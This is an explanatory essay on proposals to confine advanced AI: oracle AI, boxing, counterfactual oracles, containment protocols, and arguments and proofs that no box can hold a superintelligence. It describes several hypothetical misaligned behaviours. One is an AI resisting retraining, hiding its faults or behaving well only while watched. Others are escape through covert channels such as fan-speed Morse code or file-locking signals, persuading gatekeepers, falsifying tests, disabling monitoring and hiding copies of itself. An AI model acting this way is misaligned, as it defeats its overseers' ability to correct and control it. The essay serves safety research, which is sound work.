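# Oracle AI, counterfactual oracles and AI boxing: proposals to confine advanced AI and what became of them

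## Question-answering AI and confinement: the basic ideas

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted output is answers to questions. A box is the set of physical, software and informational barriers that keep an AI from affecting anything outside except through the channels its operators allow. Writers also call this "confinement" or "containment". Proposals usually combine the two by putting an oracle inside a box, and both ideas predate today's chatbots. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a forum devoted partly to AI safety, credits the name "Oracle AI" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

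From the early 1990s to about 2020, most people who wrote about confining AI had in mind a hypothetical superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. They argued mainly from first principles and drew some ideas from computer security.

### Why confine a useful machine

Suppose a drug company has such a system and wants a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme in tumours. The system runs on computers in a locked room with no network connection. A chemist types the question, and the answer appears as text on a screen.

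Suppose also that the developers got its goal slightly wrong. They wanted drugs that help patients, but they trained the system by scoring each molecule it proposed on a laboratory test of how tightly the molecule binds to the enzyme. Training produced a system that pursues high scores on that test, and a molecule can bind very tightly and still destroy the liver. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers intended.

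In a weak system the fault is a nuisance, and chemists can notice the toxicity, change the test and retrain. A very capable system is harder to repair. If it pursues high scores on the old test, retraining it on a new one will make it do worse on the old one. If it can also model its own situation, it has a reason to hide the fault or prevent the retraining, even without malice. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from this kind of worry: a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed, and solving that problem in general had turned out harder than people expected.

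Developers also cannot be sure of the system's goals from watching its behavior, because a system that expects correction has a reason to behave well while anyone is checking. The proposal is therefore to limit what the system can do until developers have better grounds for trusting its goals.

### Agents, tools, oracles and gatekeepers

Instead of an oracle, the company could build an agent or a tool AI to help with the same problem. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code or using websites, rather than only returning text. Given the enzyme problem, an agent might order reagents, book time on a laboratory robot, read the results and order more reagents. A tool AI computes and displays options and leaves every action to a person. It might produce a table of ten thousand molecules with predicted binding and toxicity, which the chemist could sort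 as she likes. The oracle only names a molecule and, if she asks, explains how to make it.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, note that "oracle" can also mean a module that a larger system queries about one domain, and they treat computer algebra programs as primitive oracles for mathematics. The safety debate is about general oracles, which could answer questions on nearly anything. According to Sarma and Hay, such a system influences the world only through its user.

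That makes the user important. The gatekeeper is the person who reads a boxed AI's messages and has the power to release it. In a short imaginary dialogue from 2002, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has one speaker propose confining an AI to sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its original programmers, and releasing it only once they are convinced it is safe. He wrote the dialogue to introduce a role-playing game that tests whether the gatekeeper can keep refusing to release the AI.

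Sarma and Hay list several precautions that researchers had proposed for an oracle. Operators could physically secure the hardware and deny the system any direct way to manipulate objects. They could also restrict its answers to "yes" and "no", run it inside a simulated world where they could observe it, or reset it after every question so that it cannot influence its user over many conversations.

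### Lampson's confinement problem

Much of this vocabulary comes from an older, more modest problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a three-page paper from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the data being passed to the program's owner. The drug company would face this problem if it ran a vendor's chemistry software on its unpublished molecules. Lampson observed that a leak will generally leave no sign, unlike a malfunction, which shows up in wrong outputs.

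He gave seven examples of leaks, running from the obvious to the strange:

- The program remembers the data and hands it over the next time its owner calls.
- It writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
- It creates a temporary file, which it has every right to do, and lets the owner read it before the job ends.
- It sends a message to another program that the owner controls.
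- It encodes the data in the bill for its services, which the owner must see.
- It opens and closes files in a pattern that another program can detect.
- It varies how hard it works the machine, and another program on the same machine reads the pattern from changes in performance.

A confined program can leak information just by opening and closing files. Some systems forbid one program to write to a file while another is reading it, so the confined program can send one bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, and a second program can read that bit by checking whether the file is available. Lampson used three files, one to carry the bit and two to signal "sent" and "received". By cycling through them, the confined program can transmit a stream of any length without writing any data. The channel through the machine's workload is noisier and may be very slow, but codes from information theory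 can get a message through reliably as long as the program's effect on the system is not zero.

Lampson sorted the examples into three kinds. Storage channels use files and other records that the operating system keeps. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information, and the program slips something extra into them. Covert channels are routes that nobody designed to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. (Security engineers now usually apply "covert channel" to storage channels as well.)

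Lampson first proposed that a confined program must keep no memory between calls and must call no other program. The second rule is enough to ensure confinement, but he conceded that it was quite impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others, provided that each is either confined too or trusted by the customer. The operating system must be among the trusted programs, and it must block every channel. The customer specifies in advance what the program may transmit through the bill and the workload, and the operating system enforces this limit, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept a cap on how much information leaks per second. Lampson thought all this feasible in principle, though he doubted that anyone had a rigorous way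 to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Some of these measures reappear in the AI proposals with little change. Some proposals suggest resetting an oracle after each question, which follows the rule against memory. The low-bandwidth oracle builds on the cap on leakage and may choose only from a short list of answers fixed in advance.

In one respect, though, the AI problem is the reverse of Lampson's. He defined confinement as stopping a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. His caller is the customer, who owns the data and can safely receive anything. In the drug company's locked room, the caller is the chemist, and what she reads on the screen may do the harm. A system could follow all of Lampson's rules and still persuade her to do something harmful.

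### Bostrom's classification

Later writers most often borrow the classification in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It covers what he called the control problem, which *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) describes as the problem engineers face when they create a superintelligence or, rather, its precursor.

Bostrom divided the possible answers in two. Capability control limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists the main forms of capability control:

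- Boxing cuts down the interaction between the AI and the outside world.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goal, for instance through a reward it can earn only by answering well.
- Stunting holds back the AI's abilities or its information. The drug system might learn chemistry and nothing about its own developers, though a strong system may infer a good deal from very little.
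- Tripwires are tests that run without the AI's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary. Developers might leave an apparent network connection within reach and see whether the system tries it.

Motivation selection means trying to give the AI good goals. Developers could write the goals out directly, limit them to a modest scope, specify a process by which the AI can work out what its goals should be, or start with a mind that already has decent motives and enhance it. The drug company would try to get its system to pursue patients' health instead of the score on the binding test.

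The boundary between the two families is blurry, because incentive methods count as capability control but depend on the AI's goals. The counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, is a borderline case.

Bostrom also distinguished four types of system, which he called castes and which Grace (2014) summarizes in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions, and narrow superhuman oracles already exist, such as the pocket calculator. A genie carries out a high-level command, such as making an enzyme inhibitor, and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly for very long-range objectives. For example, a company might set one to reduce deaths from cancer and let it decide how. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is unlike the other three because it is not goal-directed.

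These castes overlap. On Bostrom's account, an oracle can be a tool with essentially no goals, or a full agent that can act only by giving answers. People who propose an oracle often picture the tool, but Yudkowsky, in an old reply that Grace reprints, held that they were likely to get the agent. He argued that to find a good answer, a system must decide what to think about, what to learn and which of countless possible responses to select, and that all of this is goal-directed work even if the visible result is one line of text.

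The castes also do not differ in what they could ultimately bring about, since each can more or less imitate the others. A genie can answer questions on command, and a person can carry out an oracle's blueprint step by step. Bostrom treated them as different approaches to the control problem and warned that ranking them by safety is harder than it seems. For example, an oracle gives great power to whoever asks the questions, and it can serve a bad purpose even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

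### Three separate claims

People who call a boxed oracle safe may mean that it cannot get out, that it can only answer questions, or that it has no motive to manipulate those who read its answers. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

If the drug system ran on an ordinary office server with a question-and-answer interface, it would be designed only to answer questions. But a flaw in the server's software might let it reach the network, so nobody would have shown that it couldn't get out. If it were instead back in the locked room and connected to a robot that mixes chemicals inside the same sealed walls, it might be unable to get out, but it would be doing much more than answering questions.

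Theorists worried most about an AI that is securely confined and can only output text, but still has a motive to escape. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the box is perfect but note that the AI can still affect the world through its answers. In their worst-case model, escape earns the AI the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release. The chemist, for example, might read that the best candidate is too complicated to describe, but that the AI could make it safely if she connected the AI to the synthesis laboratory. She might then make the connection and release the AI herself, even though the box had no flaw.

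A system could also run unconfined on an open network and have no motive to manipulate people. That lack of motive would result from its training and reward rather than from confinement.

Different kinds of evidence bear on the three claims. Security engineers can attack the box to test whether a system can get out. Whether it only answers questions depends on what its developers connect it to, which they can later change. Whether it has a motive to manipulate people depends on what training rewarded and what the system learned from it, and this is the hardest of the three to inspect from outside.

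### Chronology, 1993 to 2020

- 1993: Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, reports Eric Drexler's view that people can confine superhuman machines and use their results safely, and disputes it.
- 2002: Yudkowsky plays the first two AI-box games, in March and July, and publishes a protocol for later ones.
- 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analyse methods of controlling an oracle.
- 2012: Roman Yampolskiy, in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, treats AI boxing as a confinement problem.
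- 2013: Armstrong, in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, asks whether oracles, which look more benign than genies and sovereigns, pose a risk of their own.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, with its division between capability control and motivation selection.
- 2017: Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle.
- 2017: Sarma and Hay propose work on reliable mathematical software as a practical route into oracle safety.
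- 2019: Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible*, recommends an oracle with constrained answers and no internet access over a general-purpose agent, should superintelligence be known to be only a decade away.

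## The case for confining a powerful AI and asking it questions

The people who worked out the oracle proposal in most detail claimed only that an oracle would be safer than the same system unconfined, and easier to get right. *Thinking Inside the Box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Its lead author, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went a little further in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, where he called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", meaning AIs that act freely in the world.

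### Why an oracle rather than a free agent

Armstrong conceded at the start that a box alone would not make a superintelligence safe. A machine comparable to a human mind might reason a thousand times faster, so it could research every reply thoroughly without a noticeable delay. Its owners could copy it, train the copies in different skills and network them into something like a committee of very clever and persuasive people. Such a system could offer its reader a world without poverty or disease, provide brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

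Armstrong still thought the box worth building because it removes most of the ways out. Without manipulators, an AI loses the countless physical means of escape that access to a factory would give it, and can use only words. The drug company's guards would have to worry about the text on one screen instead of every machine in the building. Armstrong saw little prospect of persuading the world to give up AI research, and thought imperfect precautions were worth having.

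Armstrong's most original argument is that people with very different values would want the same thing from a safe oracle. He wrote that "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant for safe OAI" (his abbreviation for oracle AI). If libertarians, communists and a religious order each set out to build a free agent they would regard as safe, each group would have to give its agent most of the group's values, and the three agents would differ enormously. If they built oracles instead, all three groups would want a system that stays in its box and answers accurately.

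Armstrong compared the difficulty of building a safe oracle and a safe free agent using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated a thing is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that captured one group's values would be very long, while the description of an oracle's task looks short. On this measure, a safe free agent is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. Armstrong advised readers not to take the estimate too literally.

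The argument is good, but the gap is probably smaller than it implies. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which accurate answer a system should give. If fifty molecules block the enzyme, the drug system has to name one, and the choice may matter a lot to patients. Armstrong himself warned that an oracle could steer human development through the content of its answers. So the oracle's builders may be able to postpone the question of values, but only until the system has to choose among true statements.

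### Precautions around the box

Armstrong was also optimistic because developers could add further controls once they had a box. He discussed each one and openly acknowledged its weaknesses.

The physical measures are the best understood. He imagined an AI inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, with no moving parts under its control. Developers could surround the cage with explosives, give the trigger to a gatekeeper willing to use it, and bury everything in a concrete bunker, though none of these physical measures would protect the gatekeeper from persuasion. He preferred simple barriers to sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock, but an AI without limbs could not break down a wall.

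Limiting a system's output slows persuasion. Armstrong suggested allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each such answer carries about 1.6 bits of information, against roughly 10 bits for a probability given to three figures. A system would therefore need about 300 of these answers to spell out a hidden message of a hundred letters and spaces, but only 48 probabilities. Armstrong pointed out that richer answers require fewer follow-up questions, which offsets part of this difference. But even without a hidden message, a system can still manipulate people with an honest-looking "yes".

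Armstrong and his co-authors ranked resets as the most useful of three further measures, because an oracle that starts afresh after each run cannot carry out certain long-term plans. They ranked "fake levels of reality" second. In this setup, the AI runs on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer and cannot easily tell when it has reached the real one. Armstrong thought this useful mainly for a technical system that is asked technical questions.

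Limiting what the oracle knows came last. The drug system could infer from the chemist's question alone that its owners care about tumours, which enzyme they suspect and roughly how far their chemistry has got. A superintelligence would be better than its keepers at drawing such inferences, so they could not work out how much they had given away and might never learn that they had made a mistake.

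Other precautions aim to catch a misbehaving oracle early. Developers could limit their questions to ones they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then exhaustively check a random sample of the oracle's answers. They would have to choose the sample after the oracle had answered, so that it could not guess which questions were tests. Armstrong suggested checking about a thousand answers. If all were right, the developers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the oracle's answers were wrong. This would help rule out frequent errors, but an oracle that gave one disastrous answer in a million would almost certainly pass.

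Armstrong had less faith in bait, such as extra computing resources left in a forbidden place. He thought it was useful early in development but nearly worthless against a superintelligence. He compared it to the apple in the garden of Eden, which works as a test only while Adam and Eve are dumb.

He thought it would be better to compare several oracles. Developers would put the same question to slightly different systems that could not communicate. A lie would succeed only if every system gave the same false answer, which is unlikely if their designs and goals differ and none has information about the others' goals. This is one of the few cases where he thought restricting an oracle's information would help. Bostrom later proposed in *Superintelligence* that a simple mechanism should compare the answers and show them to people only if they all agreed. But oracles that share most of their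 design might well give the same false answer, and Armstrong judged checks of this sort too uncertain to rely on.

### Controlling what the oracle wants

Armstrong expected the largest gains to come from work on motivation. He described it as ethics in reverse, because developers already know roughly how the oracle should behave and need to find motives that would produce that behavior.

Programmers might write rules for the oracle, but even "stay in the box" would require them to define the oracle, including its copies, slightly modified copies and any other code that does the same job. The rule would also have to let waste heat leave the box but forbid a laser beam. Armstrong imagined an AI with a rule that it is no crime to painlessly kill someone who will die within a microsecond anyway. If the AI could redefine a thousand years as a microsecond, the rule would permit it to kill anyone.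 A new theory of physics could also undermine the rules by convincing the system that the "electrons" they mention did not exist. The oracle's specification would have to include all these definitions, which makes it much longer than the argument from values suggests.

Developers could instead train the oracle by reward and feedback, which can teach concepts that nobody knows how to write down. But they could not be sure what the system had learned, or whether it would apply the same concepts after training. Armstrong also noted that human feedback gives the AI practice at social engineering, since it learns which responses lead people to reward it.

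The last approach is to write a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much the AI should prefer them. Anyone who could write a safe one for an oracle could probably write one for an unconfined AI, and would not need the oracle. Armstrong therefore hoped only for useful parts of such a function. One is a steep discount on future rewards. If each day counted half as much as the day before, a reward thirty days away would count for about a billionth of the same reward today, and the oracle would rarely have reason to pursue long plots. Another part would make the oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people, an idea close to the counterfactual oracle.

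He called the exercise "generally discouraging". He thought the physical measures were necessary in every case but not enough, and he found the others insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. He blamed a lack of research and thought that progress might take little effort.

### Yampolskiy's safe questions

Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) focuses on one of these layers, the channel between the AI and its users. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to formalize the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of making a simulated world leakproof. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017), the 2012 paper grades levels of communication by how much information passes and proposes a protocol meant to keep hidden messages out of the AI's replies.

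Open-ended questions are at the dangerous end of such a scale, because they leave room for social engineering. Yampolskiy wanted operators to ask only "safe questions", which he defined as questions that a person could answer without the AI. His example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. She has no reason to prefer either, so she asks the AI which to try first. The reply takes a single bit. If exactly one cure works, choosing at random would delay her by eighteen months on average. A truthful AI would save her that time, and a lying one would delay her by at most three years, the same as a wrong guess.

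A group of experts could review each question before the AI received it. Yampolskiy also wanted all supervision and maintenance to go through unintelligent programs with no option to release the AI, so that the AI would gain nothing directly by persuading an operator. He held that the protocol would prevent leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it.

The reasoning is convincing for one question but weaker over many, because the AI can choose its answers as a sequence. Twenty yes/no answers allow more than a million sequences, and an AI with its own aims could pick the one that suits it best, even though each answer alone looks like one a coin flip might have produced. The protocol also works only while the operators follow it, and they will often want to ask a question that doesn't meet the definition.

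In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped only that his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. As an example of a covert channel, the essay describes an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

### Containment as an engineering programme

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock and Kramár worked with Yampolskiy to turn these ideas into something a software team could build. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as a human at most cognitive tasks. It starts from the problem that a careful research team will want to test an AGI thoroughly before using it, but the tests themselves may be dangerous.

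Armstrong's oracle would do useful work while confined. Babcock and colleagues agreed that containment was no long-term solution and instead saw it as a research tool, for use while developing an AGI that learns what people value or one that helps its makers find and fix its faults. An AGI with both properties would not need a container, but experience with software suggested to them that nobody would build one correctly on the first try.

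The container therefore has to protect the tests as well as the outside world. Babcock and colleagues assumed that an AGI with almost any goal would tend to seek self-preservation, self-improvement and more resources. An unsafe one might falsify test results, disable the monitoring, hide dormant copies of itself in the hardware's built-in software or break into other computers. They considered an air gap, the physical disconnection of a computer from the internet, insufficient because an AGI behind one can still corrupt the tests researchers use to decide whether to let it out.

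How an AGI would likely attack its confinement depends on its abilities. An AGI good at strategy and hacking might escape through security flaws, and one with strong technical ability might find surprising covert channels. A socially skilled AGI might talk its way out, and other strengths, such as economic productivity, might let it make threats or tempting offers.

Existing software offered weak protection. The three authors searched a public database of known flaws for common sandboxes and virtual machines, which are programs that run other software with restricted access to the computer. Every major product they looked at had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested there were many more. They proposed combining several different kinds of products so that a flaw in one would not open the whole container. Alarms between the layers would be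 important, because without them an AGI could try repeatedly and keep whatever progress it made.

Turchin (2021) later extended the layered approach with an idealized design that organizes known boxing ideas into levels of defense, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. He rated confinement a low-quality solution by itself but thought it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure.

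Babcock and colleagues devoted much of their attention to the burden containment would place on researchers. They expected researchers to refuse heavy restrictions, or to accept them until the restrictions got in the way and then break something important to get around them. So they sorted containment methods by what a team would tolerate.

| Level | Who might accept it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
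| Light | Teams that don't yet have an AGI and want tools that are simple and convenient | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Teams that know they may have human-level AI and can bear modest costs | Stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs; outside supervision, tested with varied drills; specialized hardware |
| Heavy | Teams that assume a superintelligence and put security ahead of nearly everything else | A few yes/no questions, with the answers shuffled; computation in encrypted form; a data center in a very inaccessible place |

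They thought light containment would probably fail against a superintelligence but could still help a team that had made a breakthrough without noticing. Only heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence, and developers who used it would fall behind in a race with others.

The container could also interfere with other safety work. Developers would want to withhold information that could help an AGI escape, such as books on psychology, details about the staff and manuals for its own hardware. But a system meant to learn human values needs information about what people want, and the same information helps it to manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues expected this conflict to make hiding information less effective, and they had no solution.

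### Russell's fallback and the advocates' assumptions

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely cited AI textbook, recommended an offline oracle only as a fallback, for people who knew that superintelligence was a decade away. He preferred to build machines that treat human choices as evidence about the machines' own goals, and the oracle was for a situation where there was no time to finish that work. He thought an oracle would have an incentive to escape its box, because more computing power and some control over the questions would help it answer well.

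Russell, Armstrong and Yampolskiy were all recommending a way to run a machine that did not yet exist, and most of the precautions depend on the circumstances in which someone would run it. The advocates pictured those circumstances in much the same way:

- Few people would use the system. Babcock and colleagues wrote that only a very small number would need to deal with an AGI directly. In slides on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Babcock rated publishing an AGI's output as much riskier than showing it to developers.
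- Those people would be carefully chosen and trained. Armstrong spoke of finding the least corruptible gatekeeper available. Babcock and colleagues wanted to screen and train the operators, and to warn everyone nearby that a harmless-looking act, such as plugging something in, could release the AI. They also worried about an employee who might free it on purpose.
- The system would stay in one place. Armstrong had his bunker. Babcock and colleagues expected a cluster of computers in a single data center, with connections to one another and none to the internet.
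- The developers would decide what the system learned from. Babcock and colleagues thought that secrets were easier to keep from a contained AGI than from ordinary attackers, because researchers control all of the information it receives.
- The developers would be willing to wait. Armstrong's random checks require people to work through a thousand answers by hand, and Yampolskiy's protocol releases one bit at a time after experts have reviewed the question. Babcock and colleagues doubted that developers in a race would accept such delays, and they designed the lighter levels of containment for teams that would not.

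## The case that no box can hold a more intelligent system

Armstrong and Yampolskiy admitted that a superintelligence might defeat their precautions, but they thought the precautions worth having. Other writers have argued that no box can hold a system much more intelligent than its keepers. Vernor Vinge based his argument on how fast such a system would think, while the philosopher David Chalmers based his on the fact that people have to look at what it does. Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors offered a mathematical proof.

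### Vinge's fast prisoner

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He was answering Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, who held that people could bind a superhuman machine with rules or physical confinement, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

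Those years pass very quickly for the masters:

| Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 8-hour working day | 913 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years |

If the drug company's chemist took five minutes to read an answer and type her next question, the system would have nine and a half years to plan its reply. At the thousandfold speed Armstrong imagined, a year of thought would take nearly nine hours.

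But the ratio only measures thinking time. If the chemist types fifty messages in a day, those messages are all the system learns about her that day, whether it has eight hours to study them or nine centuries. It can prepare a speech for as long as it likes, but it can only find out whether the speech works by trying it on her, and a failed attempt may put her on guard. A system that may only answer "yes" or "no" also has just two possible replies, however long it thinks. So speed makes an open-ended conversation much more dangerous but adds less danger to a short exchange in a fixed format.

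Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ in kind, and he thought it was the better guide to what was coming. The prisoner in his thought experiment, however, is an ordinary human who thinks very fast. A strongly superhuman prisoner would presumably be harder to hold, but Vinge did not work out that case.

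He objected separately to Drexler's other suggestion, that developers build rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that human competition would favor the more dangerous models. This prediction about what people will choose applies equally to a restrictive box.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

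Chalmers wanted to keep the system away from the real world altogether. He presented the idea at a conference in 2009 and published the full argument in 2010. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of the talk, lists his maxims: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets a person out of a simulated world.

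The drug company might give its system a simulated laboratory with simulated patients. The system could act freely there, and the laws of the simulated world would prevent its actions from affecting anything outside. The developers would watch how it behaved in many such worlds before deciding whether to give it access to the real one.

Chalmers then argued that a perfect version of this is either impossible or pointless. A system is useful or interesting only if it has some effect on people, and at the very least they have to observe it. Once they do, information has left the simulated world. The observers can also open the box, because they presumably have some way to give the system more access if they decide to. If it can talk to them, it can describe everything it would do outside, such as curing diseases and saving people who will otherwise die within months. (Chalmers referred readers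 to Yudkowsky's AI-box games.)

A system that cannot talk to anyone may still escape. If it has read human texts, it can model human psychology and behave in ways that lead observers to let it out. Chalmers therefore thought developers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They would have to avoid communicating with the system or telling it anything about people, and remove any quirk in the simulated world that might hint at a designer. Even then, a very capable system might find hints the developers had missed or, even without hints, plan for the possibility that somebody was watching.

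Chalmers concluded that a leakproof world is an unattainable ideal, and that a superintelligence that wants to leave one almost certainly will. He still recommended building AI in virtual worlds. His argument involves human-level AI, AI that exceeds it, and AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse, a comparison he makes in *The Singularity*, a later reply to his commentators. He thought confinement was hopeless only for the third level. For the first two, he expected at least an initial period in which people could watch the systems without handing over control.

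A useful system almost certainly has to affect somebody, but to escape, it also needs output that carries enough to persuade and reaches a person who can open the box. Usefulness and leakage both come in degrees, and more of one doesn't always mean more of the other. In Yampolskiy's example of two candidate cures, a single bit of output is very useful but would hardly be enough to persuade anyone to do anything. Chalmers's argument is strongest against boxes that allow free conversation with somebody who can open them.

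His remedy is harder to defend than his diagnosis. A system that designs drugs for people has to know a lot about people. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so these models start with the knowledge that Chalmers wanted to keep out.

Chalmers also noted that simulating anything like a whole physical world would take immense computing power, which would limit how capable the system could become. A world with simpler physics would need less, with the minds running as separate programs, much as in video games. If the developers disliked what they found, Chalmers thought it might be morally unacceptable to switch the simulation off, because killing conscious inhabitants would amount to genocide. They could slow its clock instead. That would also remove the speed advantage of Vinge's prisoner, but the developers would lose much of the benefit of owning a fast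 machine.

### A proof from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue instead from the theory of computation. They start with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether another program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a second program that takes any program's code and uses the first to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. The second program would then do the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "loops". When the second program is given its own code, the prediction is wrong either way.

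Alfonseca and colleagues defined a function, Harm(R, D), that takes a program R and its input D. It must return TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not, and it must always return an answer. A second function, Control(R, D), would block the program when Harm returns TRUE and let it run otherwise. They then proved that Harm cannot exist:

1. Assume that Harm exists and is right about every program and input.
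2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. It runs T on I, and then it runs HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. T has no connection to the outside world, so it harms nobody while it runs. HaltHarm does harm only if it reaches the second instruction, and it gets there only if T stops on I.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with the input (T, I). The answer is TRUE if T stops on I, and FALSE if T runs forever.
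5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for T and I. They could have been any program and any input, so Harm would solve it in every case. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm does not exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of this kind of program. It goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to about four quintillion, but nobody has proved it. So although the program is a few lines long and easy to read, nobody yet knows for certain whether it will ever open the safe.

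To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that its program must be able to simulate any other program and that its input, the state of the world, may be arbitrarily complex. They concluded that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof is valid, but it uses "containment" in an unusual sense. A machine counts as containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed room that blocks every action fails this definition because it also blocks harmless ones. The revised version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), makes this clearer. It begins by supposing that a perfect box already exists and that experts are testing the AI inside to decide whether to release it. The theorem is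 about that test, not about whether the box holds. Keeping the drug company's computer off the network, for example, confines the AI without requiring anyone to predict its behavior.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the core of the impossibility argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who in 1953 extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what a program does. Its main point is that the impossibility applies to a procedure that must handle any program, whereas developers need to know about the one they have written. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is perfectly predictable. CSER added that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

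Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assumed a machine that can run any program. They also held that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. A machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. CSER answered that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that even a very capable AI would have little reason to run them. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for what they choose to work on.

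CSER has the stronger mathematical argument, but it conceded that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to foresee in practice. The locked room already presents this difficulty, because the system only names a molecule and the harm depends on what the chemist does with it. The difficulty doesn't arise in the proof, where harm is a labelled procedure that the program either runs or doesn't.

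The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that refuses every program it can't prove safe. Harm, the procedure in the theorem, must classify both harmful and harmless programs correctly, whereas this checker's only errors are refusals of harmless programs. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

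Pérez-Acle worked out how far this goes, with harm defined as one forbidden operation. A gatekeeper with unlimited time can confirm every unsafe program by running it until the forbidden operation occurs, but it cannot confirm every safe one, because however long it has waited, the next step may be the forbidden one. It can still keep a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. Engineers already rely on this. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. The Ethereum network limits how much computing each transaction may do. A runtime monitor intercepts the forbidden operation when the program attempts it, without having to predict it.

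Hard cases were rare among programs not designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Methods that relied only on firm evidence classified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe, with no errors. He also tested 2.2 million longer random programs. Excluding those he could not classify, running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one.

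However, a superintelligence trying to get past a checker would design a program for that purpose rather than submit random ones. It could write a program that passes its own code to the checker, opens the safe if the verdict is "safe", and otherwise does nothing. Any checker that must always give a verdict, and do so in less time than the program takes to run, will be wrong about a program like this. A cautious checker refuses it, and the only loss is a program that would have done nothing.

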